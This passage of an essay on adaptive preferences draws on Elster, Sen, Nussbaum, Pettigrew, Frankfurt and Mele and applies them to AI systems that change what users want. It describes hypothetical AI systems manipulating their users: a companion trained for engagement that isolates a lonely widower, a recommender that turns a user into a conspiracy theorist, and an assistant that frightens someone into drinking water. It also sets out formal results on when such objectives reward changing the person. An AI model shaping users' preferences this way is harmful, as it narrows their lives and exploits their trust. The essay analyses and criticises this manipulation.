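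Even a well-informed yes both before and after a choice can be the wrong guide, as Pettigrew shows with the story of the Unhappy Parent. This time, before deciding, he values both possible lives greatly, and life as a parent slightly more. If he stays child-free, his values won't change, and he will feel a slight regret. If he adopts, he will come to value his life as a parent rather little, but the child-free alternative even less. He would therefore approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it, yet it would leave him with a life he hardly values instead of one he would have valued highly. Pettigrew concludes that he would do better to stay child-free and live with the regret.

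Asking him twice doesn't reveal this, because each time he only compares the two lives by the standards he has at the time. His answers don't show that he has come to value both lives far less. A critic could reply that he wanted to be a parent all along, and that nobody can measure his earlier enthusiasm and his later gloom on a single scale. That reply is hard to defend when the drop is this large, though smaller drops would be much harder to judge.

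An AI companion could put someone in a similar position, since people can come to seek its company more while enjoying it less. A user might want a companion before she has one and still prefer to keep it a year later, even though she values her life with it less than she valued her life before.

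## The case for a standard outside the person's preferences

Pettigrew could tell that the Unhappy Parent had chosen badly because the man valued his life much less after adopting. If he had learned to value it highly instead, Pettigrew would have found nothing wrong, however little the life offered. People can learn to be content with very little, and an AI scored on a user's contentment may do as well by lowering the user's hopes as by improving his life. To object to that, we need a way of judging lives that doesn't depend entirely on how people rate their own.

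### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he declares them sour. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) uses the story against utilitarianism, which he takes to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

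The fable is slightly misleading, because the fox has a false belief about the grapes. In a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a purer case, in which the fox makes no mistake and just stops wanting them. Elster separates false beliefs from adapted preferences with the example of a man who misses a promotion. The man may misread the situation and tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or he may adapt his preferences and decide that the top job isn't worth having. Evidence could correct his view of his superiors but may not change his view of the job.

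Elster thinks people adapt because it is painful to want many things they can't have. The process relieves the pain without their choosing it, "behind my back", as he puts it. A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what he can get, but he sets out to change his wants and knows why. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can improve a person's life without reducing their autonomy. People who adapt tend to think less of what they can't have, and often end up wanting even less than they could get, while people who plan their characters try to see more good in what they have.

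Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation is bad for autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. It can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since hardly anyone consciously cultivates a desire for food or sleep. Requiring people to approve of their own desires doesn't help either. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want only obedient desires. She disapproves of her wish not to wash the dishes, yet that wish may be more her own than the disapproval. Colburn argues that adaptation is bad for autonomy because it works by covert influence, which means the person is necessarily unaware of its explanation.

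### Would the preference reverse?

We can rarely watch a preference form, so Elster looks for signs of adaptation in how people's preferences change when their options do. He considers a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, moves anyway, and comes to prefer it. The labourer may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. If he learned something, sending him back to the farm shouldn't by itself undo the change, but if he only adapted, he will come to prefer the farm again. In that case he would approve of either place once he lived there, so his approval gives no reason to put him in one rather than the other. Sunstein's employee is similar, since she would have liked whichever health plan she got.

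The same test works when someone's options have shrunk. If the old preference returns when the options do, the preference for less was probably adaptive. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, since some addictions are irreversible as well. A preference that persists after the options widen may show that the person has learned something, or only that they are addicted.

He also suggests a check that doesn't involve changing anyone's circumstances. If somebody wants a thing, is free to have it or not, and knows this, then necessity can't have shaped the want, though other disreputable influences still could have.

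Elster also proposes that a person's preferences are autonomous only if they never strictly prefer x to y under one set of available options and y to x under another. A preference may turn into indifference, or indifference into a preference. A fox who gives up on grapes, for example, has no reason to reverse his preference between raspberries and strawberries. In another example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have called it Stoic self-mastery.

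Elster offers this condition tentatively, and it needs a restriction because learning can also flip a ranking, as when someone tries olives for the first time and likes them better than crisps. A flip is evidence of adaptation only when the person hasn't learned anything that would explain it.

### Frustration as an improvement

Escaping from adaptive preferences can make people less satisfied. Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, on the assumption that it raised people's wants faster than their incomes. These invented figures fit his description:

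| | No industry | Some industry | More industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| By industrial wants | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the state they most prefer of the three, and they rate it 10. Afterwards they wouldn't go back, but they rate their new state only 8, partly because they can now imagine something better. A utilitarian who looks only at rankings can't recommend either state, because each set of wants favours a different one. One who adds up satisfaction has to recommend against industrialising, because 10 is more than 8.

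Elster finds that recommendation unacceptable. He thinks the people have gained autonomy by no longer fitting their wants to their poverty, and that this gain can be worth some frustration. Otherwise, he says, tranquillisers would be a good way to solve social problems. He concedes that his argument has a gap, because some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could reasonably discount.

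The same pattern could easily appear in an AI's training data. An AI tutor that shows a bored student how much more she could do with her life may get worse ratings from her than one that keeps her amused. Developers who look only at the ratings would train the tutor to stop showing her this.

Elster's argument relies on autonomy, though, and he says he can't define which wants are autonomous, only list some of the ways in which wants can fail to be autonomous. A standard that is easier to observe may be better for deciding whether a contented person has less than they should.

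### What people are able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed judging lives by what people are able to do and be. Sen called these real opportunities capabilities and distinguished them from functionings, the things a person actually does and is, such as being well fed or taking part in community life. A man who fasts and a man who is starving may be equally hungry, but only the first could eat if he chose to.

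Sen's worry about relying on people's own reports was partly empirical. He discussed a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3 percent of the widows did. He thought it more likely that the widows had learned not to complain, or not to notice, than that they were so much healthier. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation in this broad sense as subjective well-being higher than a person's objective circumstances warrant, and treats Elster's fox as one type of it. A widow who never expected good health has not given up a desire, as the fox gave up wanting the grapes, but her contentment is still weak evidence that she is well.

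In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She relies instead on a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health, education and the ability to live with and care about other people. She acknowledges that many women have not wanted some of these capabilities for themselves, so insisting on them means going against what women seem to prefer, as well as what men have preferred for them.

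Carroll and colleagues' model can express an outside standard quite simply. Instead of a different reward function for each cognitive state, designers would use a single function W(s, a, s′) that takes no account of what the person currently wants, and the AI would maximise

E_π[ Σ W(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since W might score conspiracy videos low and exercise high. As with the initial-reward objective, the AI would also gain nothing from Bob's approval itself.

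The AI might still have reason to change what people want in order to achieve something else. If W measured Alice's health, an assistant could score well by making her terrified of burgers. Scoring capabilities rather than functionings would reduce this danger, because the assistant would get credit for making healthy food available to Alice but not for getting her to eat it. Even so, somebody has to write W, and the two Alices' disagreement would become one about what W should include.

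### Basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep an outside standard without treating people as victims who don't know their own minds. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that don't favour such flourishing, and if the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and by experiencing better conditions. Khader drops Elster's claims that such preferences are irrational and unconscious. She also avoids saying that bad conditions caused them, because she thinks this would make people look like mere products of their surroundings.

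Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague. Outsiders who want to help, such as development agencies, start with a minimal version and work out the rest with the people concerned. She discusses at length the mistakes these outsiders are likely to make. They may take someone's choice of the best of several bad options as a sign of what that person really wants, or see deprivation in a life that is only unfamiliar. They may also overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger the husband she depends on for income and physical safety. The woman cares about her health, and changing her preferences wouldn't help her.

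These warnings are useful, but they raise a problem for the definition. Khader allows that an adaptive preference can still lead to a rational choice, and in such cases she would change the conditions and leave the preference alone. The reviewer asks why anyone should call such a preference adaptive when nothing seems wrong with it. It would be simpler to say that the woman is choosing sensibly in a terrible situation.

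### In defence of adapted preferences

Many adaptive preferences seem healthy. A student who realises she will never be good enough to play the piano professionally may gradually lose interest in concert halls and come to love teaching. She would be no better off if she kept longing for a career she couldn't have. Some philosophers therefore argue that adaptive preferences are often rational, and that we can find the bad ones by asking how the person herself appraises them. The teacher can think about how she came to love teaching and still be glad that she does.

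It is hard to say how much reflection this requires. People can endorse a foolish preference after brief reflection, but almost nobody could survey every alternative with full information. The later self also makes the appraisal, so it is open to the same doubts as her approval of an AI that has changed her.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that adaptation doesn't take away a preference's authority, so if a preference should be set aside, there must be some other reason. This fits the examples fairly well. The piano teacher and Sen's widows have all fitted their hopes to their circumstances, and the widows' case is troubling because they are ill. Dorsey's view works less well when we ask what someone's contentment proves. If we know that the widows would have reported good health in almost any condition, we have a reason to examine them even before we know whether they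 are ill.

The charge of adaptation has met the most resistance over disability. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, cites growing evidence that disabled people report being no worse off than other people, and sometimes better off. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who wrote *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), warns against explaining these reports away as adaptation. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes her comparison with older prejudices. She argues that most people now think it common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, but most people in the 1950s thought the same about being gay.

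Her warning is persuasive because the charge is so hard to answer. If a disabled woman's unhappiness is taken as evidence that disability is bad, and her happiness only as evidence that she has adapted, nothing she reports can count in favour of her life. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that the two most common accounts of adaptive preference, based on autonomy and on well-being, do not justify dismissing disabled people's testimony as a group. Someone who wants to discount a particular person's testimony needs evidence about that person.

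Begon also thinks that some of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the term "adaptive preference". Calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is bad for the person who has it, or that it is a poor guide to what others owe her. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, and she may not care whether the local library has a ramp, but the library should still build one.

### Good for one self and bad for the other

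In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) connects this debate with the one about transformative experience. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who holds it, depending on the point in their life from which we judge it.

Suppose a young woman's village expects her to marry and keep house, but she could, with some difficulty, leave to train as a nurse. Either life would transform her. She stays, and by forty she is devoted to her household and has no interest in nursing. Keeping house may now be better for the woman she has become than nursing would be, since her attachments and satisfactions are all at home. But the woman she was at eighteen might have done better to leave and become someone who loved nursing. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be correct on the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

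If she is right, an outside standard has different uses before and after a person's preferences change. Beforehand, it gives helpers a reason to keep the better option available, even if the person would be content with the worse one. Afterwards, it may give them no reason to move the person away from what that person now loves. An AI developer that steered users into a narrow life couldn't defend doing so by showing that they would now be worse off outside it, because the steering could still have harmed them.

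### The lonely man

Walter is a seventy-year-old widower who starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. At first he would much rather play cards at his club. Over the next three years, two of his friends die, another moves away, and the club closes. By the end he would rather talk to the companion than play cards with anyone, and he says people are hard work.

His remark is a small sign of adaptation, since he is belittling what he can no longer have. His ranking has also reversed, which violates Elster's condition unless he has learned something that explains the change. He hardly knew the companion when he first ranked it below an evening of cards, and he may since have learned that he enjoys long talks about naval history, which bored everyone at the club.

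The obvious test is to widen Walter's options. Suppose a new card club opens nearby and a neighbour offers to drive him. If he is soon playing every week and neglecting the companion, his preference was probably adaptive. If he refuses a single invitation, that shows very little, because most people would find a first evening among strangers awkward after three years at home. If he goes for several months and still prefers the companion, he may have learned what suits him, but he may also be hooked. Gausen reports that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, which is a reason to find out whether Walter still enjoys his evenings.

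Khader's warning about choices among bad options suggests a simpler explanation. Walter may prefer the companion to an empty flat but not to people, and he may have stopped mentioning cards because nobody can offer him a game. If so, there is nothing wrong with his preferences, and he needs a club where he can play cards with other people.

In this version of the story, the companion is the best option he has left. It didn't cause his friends' deaths or the club's closing, and taking it away would leave him lonelier. The sensible response is to give him more options.

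In another version, the companion narrows his options. Its developers have trained it to maximise the time he spends with it, and it has learned to save its liveliest conversation for club nights and to agree warmly whenever he complains about his friends. He starts staying in, and they stop calling. He ends up with the same preference and contentment, and he would answer a survey the same way. But here the AI helped cause the scarcity he adapted to, so his contentment does not justify what it did.

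Profit alone doesn't show which version is true. Elster makes a similar point about rulers, who benefit when their subjects want little. He thinks the subjects usually adapt because they find their frustration unbearable, not because adapting benefits the rulers. A company can likewise make money from Walter's loneliness without having caused it. To find out whether it did, someone would have to examine how the companion affected his opportunities as well as how he feels about them.

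The harmless version can also turn into the harmful one without anybody intending it. Walter turns down a few invitations because his evenings at home are pleasant, and eventually his neighbours stop inviting him. A developer could watch for this by checking whether users have fewer people to turn to after a year with the companion, although a decline in Walter's case might only reflect his age.

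### Paternalism

Walter might reasonably object that how he spends his evenings is nobody else's business. Nussbaum's main reply to this kind of objection is that the political goal is to give people capabilities, which they may then choose not to use. A companion built on this principle would tell Walter about the new club and help him arrange a lift. If he preferred to stay in, it would talk to him about naval history as usual. Refusing to talk on club nights to force him out would treat a functioning, in this case actually going to the club, as the goal.

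This answers much of the complaint but not all of it. Nussbaum grants that her idea of choice gives critical reasoning a place that it doesn't have in many actual lives. Some capabilities also fade if people don't use them. A man who speaks to nobody for five years may lose the ability to hold a conversation, and being welcome at the club then does him little good. Protecting his ability to enjoy company may require him to have some, which brings the companion closer to pressuring him to go out.

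Khader answers the charge by proposing that outsiders and the people they mean to help decide together what to do. This is attractive in Walter's case, but the companion is badly placed to lead the discussion because its influence on him is part of the subject. His daughter might do better, though she has her own biases and may simply be embarrassed that her father talks to a machine. Barnes (2016) stresses that discussing a marginalised group, such as disabled people, is epistemically different from discussing other subjects. If Walter were housebound, his daughter would have good reason to trust his account of his evenings over her own picture of them.

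The outside standard is most convincing about things that almost everyone needs. We don't have to consult Walter's preferences to know that he should have food, and that an AI that taught him to be content without it would have wronged him. But Walter is fed, housed and in fair health. He and his daughter disagree about whether he can flourish with only an AI for company, and a list of needs minimal enough for both of them to accept wouldn't settle that. She could add human company to the list, as Nussbaum does, but he could answer that he has tried both human company and an AI's.

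## The case for counting all the selves

Walter preferred cards at seventy and the companion at seventy-three, so he has no single view that could settle the disagreement with his daughter. Defenders of the earlier self count only the first preference, and defenders of the later self count only the second. It seems fairer to count both, and Pettigrew has worked out how a person might do that.

He thinks that someone making a decision makes it on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, much as a government decides for citizens who want different things. What a self values at a given time is its local utility. The person shouldn't decide by their present local utilities alone, but should combine those of all their selves into what he calls global utilities. For each option, they take the whole history of the world that would follow, including how they would value that history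 at each point in their life. They give each self in the history a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

G(h) = Σ w_i · u_i(h),

where u_i(h) is the value that self i places on the history h and w_i is that self's weight. They should then choose the option with the highest total.

The present self sets the weights, but Pettigrew thinks it normally has to give every other self some weight, because they are all parts of the same person. It can refuse when another self's values are morally abhorrent, so someone who now finds eating meat indefensible can ignore the self who enjoyed it. It may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for its benefit, or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. Otherwise it is largely free to favour the selves it identifies with, as people favour their friends and family, or to treat all of them as equally as possible.

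### The two parents in numbers

Pettigrew tests the method on the Happy Parent and the Unhappy Parent, using these figures:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If the man doesn't adopt, his values stay the same, so the child-free life scores 12 in the Happy Parent story and 120 in the Unhappy Parent story, whatever the weights. Suppose he gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4. For the Happy Parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, well above 12. For the Unhappy Parent, it scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, below 120.

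Pettigrew wanted the second result, because the before-and-after test had allowed a nudge into a life the man would hardly value. The first result reverses Pettigrew's initial reaction. He now accepts that a government could legitimately nudge the Happy Parent into adopting, because the man's global utilities favour adopting beforehand and will still favour it afterwards if he then gives more weight to the parent he has become than to his past self.

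The 4 and the 8 in the "after adopting" rows don't count in these sums because they record what the parent thinks of the child-free life, and if the man stays child-free, that parent never exists. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), the philosopher Krister Bykvist gives a reason for leaving such opinions out. He imagines a philosopher who must choose between a post at Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. Bykvist argues that the only attitude relevant to how good a life is for someone is the one they would have while leading it.

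Bykvist reaches this view by showing that two attractive principles conflict. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if they would favour it while leading it. The other is that if they would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the preferred life is better for them. The conflict arises when someone leading the first life would feel neutral about it (0) and dislike the second (−2), while someone leading the second would like it (6) but like the first even more (8). They would prefer the first life either way, so by the second principle it is better. But by the first principle only the second life is good for them, so the first can't be better. He concludes that preferences between two lives don't determine which is better.

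Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout any one life. Pettigrew drops that assumption, so he needs weights for the selves within each life.

### An influencer who can raise the later score

Even a small weight on the Happy Parent's future self is enough to favor adopting. With weight w on that self, adopting scores 8(1 − w) + 128w, which is more than 12 whenever w is above 1/30. A man who gave his present self 28 times as much weight as his future self should therefore still adopt.

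A later self with a small weight can still tip the decision if he values his new life enough. With the weight still at 1/4, adopting wins once the parent values that life at more than 24, far below the 128 in the table. In general, the value has to exceed 8 + 4/w, where w is the weight, so even at a weight of 1/100, adopting would win if he valued parenthood at more than 408.

This matters mainly if somebody can control the later value, rather than if it is just a fact about how people respond to children. At weights of 3/4 and 1/4, an influencer can make up for each point the present self loses by adding three points to the later self's enthusiasm. An AI trained to maximise the weighted average would therefore have a reason to produce an ecstatic later self, whatever that self was ecstatic about. It could reverse the verdict on the Unhappy Parent by making him value parenthood at more than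 96.

The method still protects people better than deferring to the later self does. If the original Bob has a weight of 3/4, turning him into a permanent conspiracy theorist scores 3/4 × (−100) + 1/4 × 100 = −50 per step, while leaving him alone scores 10. Converting him would score higher only if the AI made him fanatical enough to rate each showing above 340.

Counting all the selves also lets the earlier self object to how a change comes about, since each self values the whole history and not just the outcome. Pettigrew points out that if we ask people only afterwards, even a government that used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might get their approval. Suppose the child-free man rates being blackmailed into adoption at −100 instead of 8. With the parent's value still at 128, adopting then scores −43. But adopting would still win if the parent valued his life at more than 348,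 so the objection only makes the earlier self harder to override.

A defender could say that an enthusiasm produced by an influencer deserves no weight at all. Pettigrew gives no weight to abhorrent values, and although a fondness for an AI companion is hardly abhorrent, extending the exception to manufactured enthusiasm seems reasonable. But then how the preference arose would decide the case, before any averaging began.

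### Whether the selves share a scale

All these sums assume that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from another. If the parent's 128 were worth only 12.8 on the child-free man's scale, adopting would score 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 12.8 = 9.2, and the man should stay child-free, even though nothing in his preferences at either time would be different.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of several options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Pettigrew replies that the theorem doesn't apply to his method because his method combines numerical strengths of preference, not rankings. This reply works only if we can compare those strengths between selves, and Pettigrew (2018) devotes a chapter of *Choosing for Changing Selves* to whether we can. One way of comparing them that he discusses is the zero-one rule, which sets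 every self's least favourite option at 0 and its favourite at 1.

The zero-one rule would stop an influencer from winning by producing ecstasy. The child-free man gives the child-free life 1 and parenthood 0, and the happy parent can give parenthood no more than 1, however much he loves it. At a weight of 1/4, adopting scores 1/4 and staying child-free scores 1. But the Unhappy Parent puts parenthood first both before and after adopting, so for him adopting scores 1 and staying child-free scores 0. The rule ranks adopting first even though he would hardly value that life, because it does not register that his valuation fell from 128 to 12. A scale that can register such a fall can also register a rise that somebody has engineered, so it is hard to see how one scale could both give the right answer about the Unhappy Parent and be safe from an influencer.

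### Who sets the weights

The weights belong to the person, not to whoever is trying to influence that person. An outsider who wants to respect the weights has to find out what they are, and Pettigrew suggests looking at what the person says and has chosen before, and at what other people say and choose. For example, people tend to give less weight to future selves they don't identify with, so a man who says he can't recognise himself in the father he would become is probably giving that father very little weight.

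An AI assistant with years of a user's conversations would have plenty of this evidence, but it could also change the weights. Suppose the Happy Parent first gives his future self a weight of 1/40, so adopting scores 11, just short of 12. After warm conversations with the assistant about what sort of father he would be, he identifies with that man a little more. The weight rises to 1/20, and adopting now scores 14. The assistant hasn't changed how much he values either life or lied to him about parenthood.

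Many people have never set any weights. For them, Pettigrew would require strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge both before and after it. One of his reasons is to keep governments from shaping what their citizens want. He admits that such evidence is hard to get.

The weights also change over time, because people usually favour whichever self they are at the moment. In Pettigrew's book, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose that working Fernando values giving to charity at 10 and to his children at 4, that retired Fernando reverses those numbers, and that each gives himself a weight of 3/4 and the other a weight of 1/4. Working Fernando's totals are 8.5 for charity and 5.5 for the children, and retired Fernando's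 are the reverse, so they still disagree even though each has counted both selves.

Pettigrew doesn't think Fernando has to average the weights as well. Someone who chooses for other people must give their interests some weight, but needn't use the weights they would choose in that position. Pettigrew thinks the same holds between one person's selves.

That is a good answer for a man making a single decision about whether to sign. It is less helpful for an assistant that manages Fernando's money for forty years, because the assistant has to choose which point in time to take the weights from. If it keeps the first set, the earlier self gets the final say, and if it keeps updating them, the later self can undo the plan. Carroll and colleagues warn that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans even if each set of weights were reasonable. They also doubt that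 weights and values can be cleanly separated. The original Bob's −100 for the videos may already include his view of how much a happy, converted Bob should count, in which case adding a weight would count that view twice.

### Adding up each moment's verdict

It is possible to count every self without asking anyone to set weights. The real-time objective lets each self score only the moments it lives through and adds up the results. In Carroll and colleagues' notation, the AI should choose the policy π that maximises

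E_π[ Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1,

where θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. The thought behind it is that whoever is living through a moment should be the judge of that moment. This works well for Derek. Every day that he spends as a miserable poet counts against the assistant, so it leaves him alone.

This way of counting the selves works badly for Bob, because converting him gave the higher total once there were three steps. Pettigrew's method lets the original Bob judge everything that will happen to him, but here he judges only the first showing, and his share of the total shrinks as the number of steps grows.

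Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem is more general. Their theorem covers a world where nothing happens by chance, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the AI can permanently switch the person from the first to the second with a particular action. If the AI's best long-run average score per step is higher by any fixed amount with the changed person than with the person left unchanged, then over a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person.

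The harm from the change is limited, while the benefit continues for as long as the AI is in use. Suppose that changing somebody causes 1,000 points of distress and protest, and that the changed person is 0.1 points happier with each interaction. The benefit equals the harm after 10,000 interactions, which at twenty a day takes 500 days. Even a very small benefit can be enough. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. Police work would change her values, and it would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her current ones. Under the real-time objective, that would be enough reason to steer her into the police, provided that her career was long enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm of the change.

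Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait raises a user's score today but erodes their trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Designers may also misjudge their system's horizon. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender can come to behave like a long-horizon planner if it picks each video for its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as watch time over a whole session, and developers keep retraining it on the results.

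The real-time objective can even favour influence that every self opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, so in either state they prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

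Carroll and colleagues think that the AI should respect a judgement on which all the person's selves agree. Bykvist's argument counts against this, since he holds that one life can be better for someone than another even if they would prefer the other whichever they led. Pettigrew also overrode a unanimous preference when he advised the Unhappy Parent to stay child-free. But his advice kept a nudger from acting, while the real-time objective would have the AI act against the wishes of every self. We can consistently accept Pettigrew's advice and reject the real-time objective if we think that an influencer should never act against unanimous opposition, and sometimes shouldn't act even with unanimous approval.

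### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), that treats unanimous approval as sufficient. A policy passes if, by every set of preferences the person could come to have, it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must pick one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Because each self compares policies only on its own scale, nobody has to weigh one self's scores against another's, and a later self's enthusiasm can't override an earlier self's objection.

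The rule does sometimes let the AI act. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they took up, but the present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. The rule gives no basis for choosing between them, although the choice determines who Taylor will become.

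In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because each showing of the videos lowers the total as measured by his original preferences. For the same reason, the AI can't nudge Diana to exercise even once. In general, if some possible self prefers doing nothing to every other policy, that self can veto all the others.

Each possible self adds a veto, even if that self never comes to exist. Suppose Bob's AI could also offer him a course on checking sources. The original Bob rates the course at 15, above the 10 he gives to being left alone. The conspiracy theorist rates it at −200, below the −100 he gives to being left alone, so the AI can't offer it. But Bob will become the conspiracy theorist only if the AI shows him the videos. If the AI had no way of showing them, the conspiracy theorist wouldn't be a possible self and the AI could offer the course, so its ability to harm Bob prevents it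 from helping him.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about Bob's recommender, but it would also rule out Diana's trainer.

When the selves agree, the rule can be too permissive. It allows Charlie's assistant to frighten him about dehydration, because even the frightened Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. It also gives the wrong answer about the Unhappy Parent. Every self he could become prefers parenthood, so the rule permits an AI to nudge him into adopting, and requires the nudge if the only alternative is to do nothing.

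## The case for judging how the preference was formed

Most people would object to how Charlie's assistant gets him to drink more water, however much he ends up drinking. It gave him a new aim by making him anxious, and an aim that comes from needless fear seems a poor guide to how anyone should treat him.

Defenders of the fifth answer start from that objection. They hold that no self has authority just because it is earlier or later. A preference has authority if it is authentic, meaning really the person's own, and that depends on how the person came to have it. This could explain why Bob's AI should leave him alone while Diana's may nudge her, even though their numbers are identical. The videos change Bob by misleading him, whereas Diana may have hired her trainer to get her off the couch.

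The hard part is saying which ways of forming a preference are good enough. Parents, friends and teachers influence everybody, and as the philosopher John Christman remarks in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), no person is self-made. A test that rejected every preference with an outside cause would leave nobody with any preferences of their own.

### Wanting one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to solve this problem without looking at the past. People have desires about their own desires, and he thought these higher-order desires determine which of their other desires are truly theirs. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses Frankfurt's example of two addicts who can't resist a drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, so it acts on him rather like an outside force. The willing addict approves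 of his craving. In Frankfurt's terms, he identifies with it, and this makes it his own.

Frankfurt's idea works well for Alice on a night when she craves a burger and wishes she didn't, but less well after a year of soothing, when she is content with her eating and with wanting to eat that way. Under his account, her new preference would then count as fully hers, and a converted Bob's new opinions would count as fully his if he were glad of them.

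Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added only that the person's desires must fit together reasonably well.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought that approval wasn't enough. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he argued that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identifying meets certain conditions, which he called procedural independence. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), this means that nothing may influence the person in a way that makes the process alien to them. If a hypnotist makes a smoker glad to smoke, for example, the gladness doesn't count. We can't tell from the gladness itself that a hypnotist produced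 it, so we have to know what happened to the smoker.

### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele used a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) to show why the past seems to matter. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought carefully for years about how to live, and she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them wholeheartedly.

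Most people would say that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own but Beth's is not. But the two women now have the same values and the same attitudes towards those values, so an account based only on their present minds has to treat them alike. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) concludes that we can distinguish such people only by their histories.

Some philosophers reply that brainwashing must also damage the victim's ability to question herself, so the twins would differ after all. Weimer doubts this, because the brainwashers could leave Beth's critical abilities intact and put the new values at the centre of her identity. She would then use those values to judge everything else in her life and rarely question them.

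Talbert defends Frankfurt's side with another of Mele's stories, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because she acted out of ill will, whatever its source. He may be right about blame, but we blame people for how they treat others, and the dean needs to show that he treated Beth acceptably. We could hold the new Beth fully responsible for neglecting her friends and still deny that her enthusiasm for philosophy excuses what he did.

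Mele's own test is whether an influence bypassed the person's abilities to control her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. Roughly, a value isn't authentically hers if such a bypass produced it and left her practically unable to give it up. Brainwashing clearly meets this description, but the videos are harder to classify. Bob thinks about them and draws conclusions, so they engage his reasoning even though they give him bad evidence.

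Forming a desire well isn't enough either. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. She chose to develop the desire but no longer governs it. Weimer quotes a condition that Mele once proposed for such cases, which is that if a person rationally judges it best to shed the desire, she must be able to do so.

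### Learning where a preference came from

Christman wanted a historical test that still left the judgment to the person. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes his original conditions. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection must also have been uninhibited, and she must have been minimally rational and free of self-deception.

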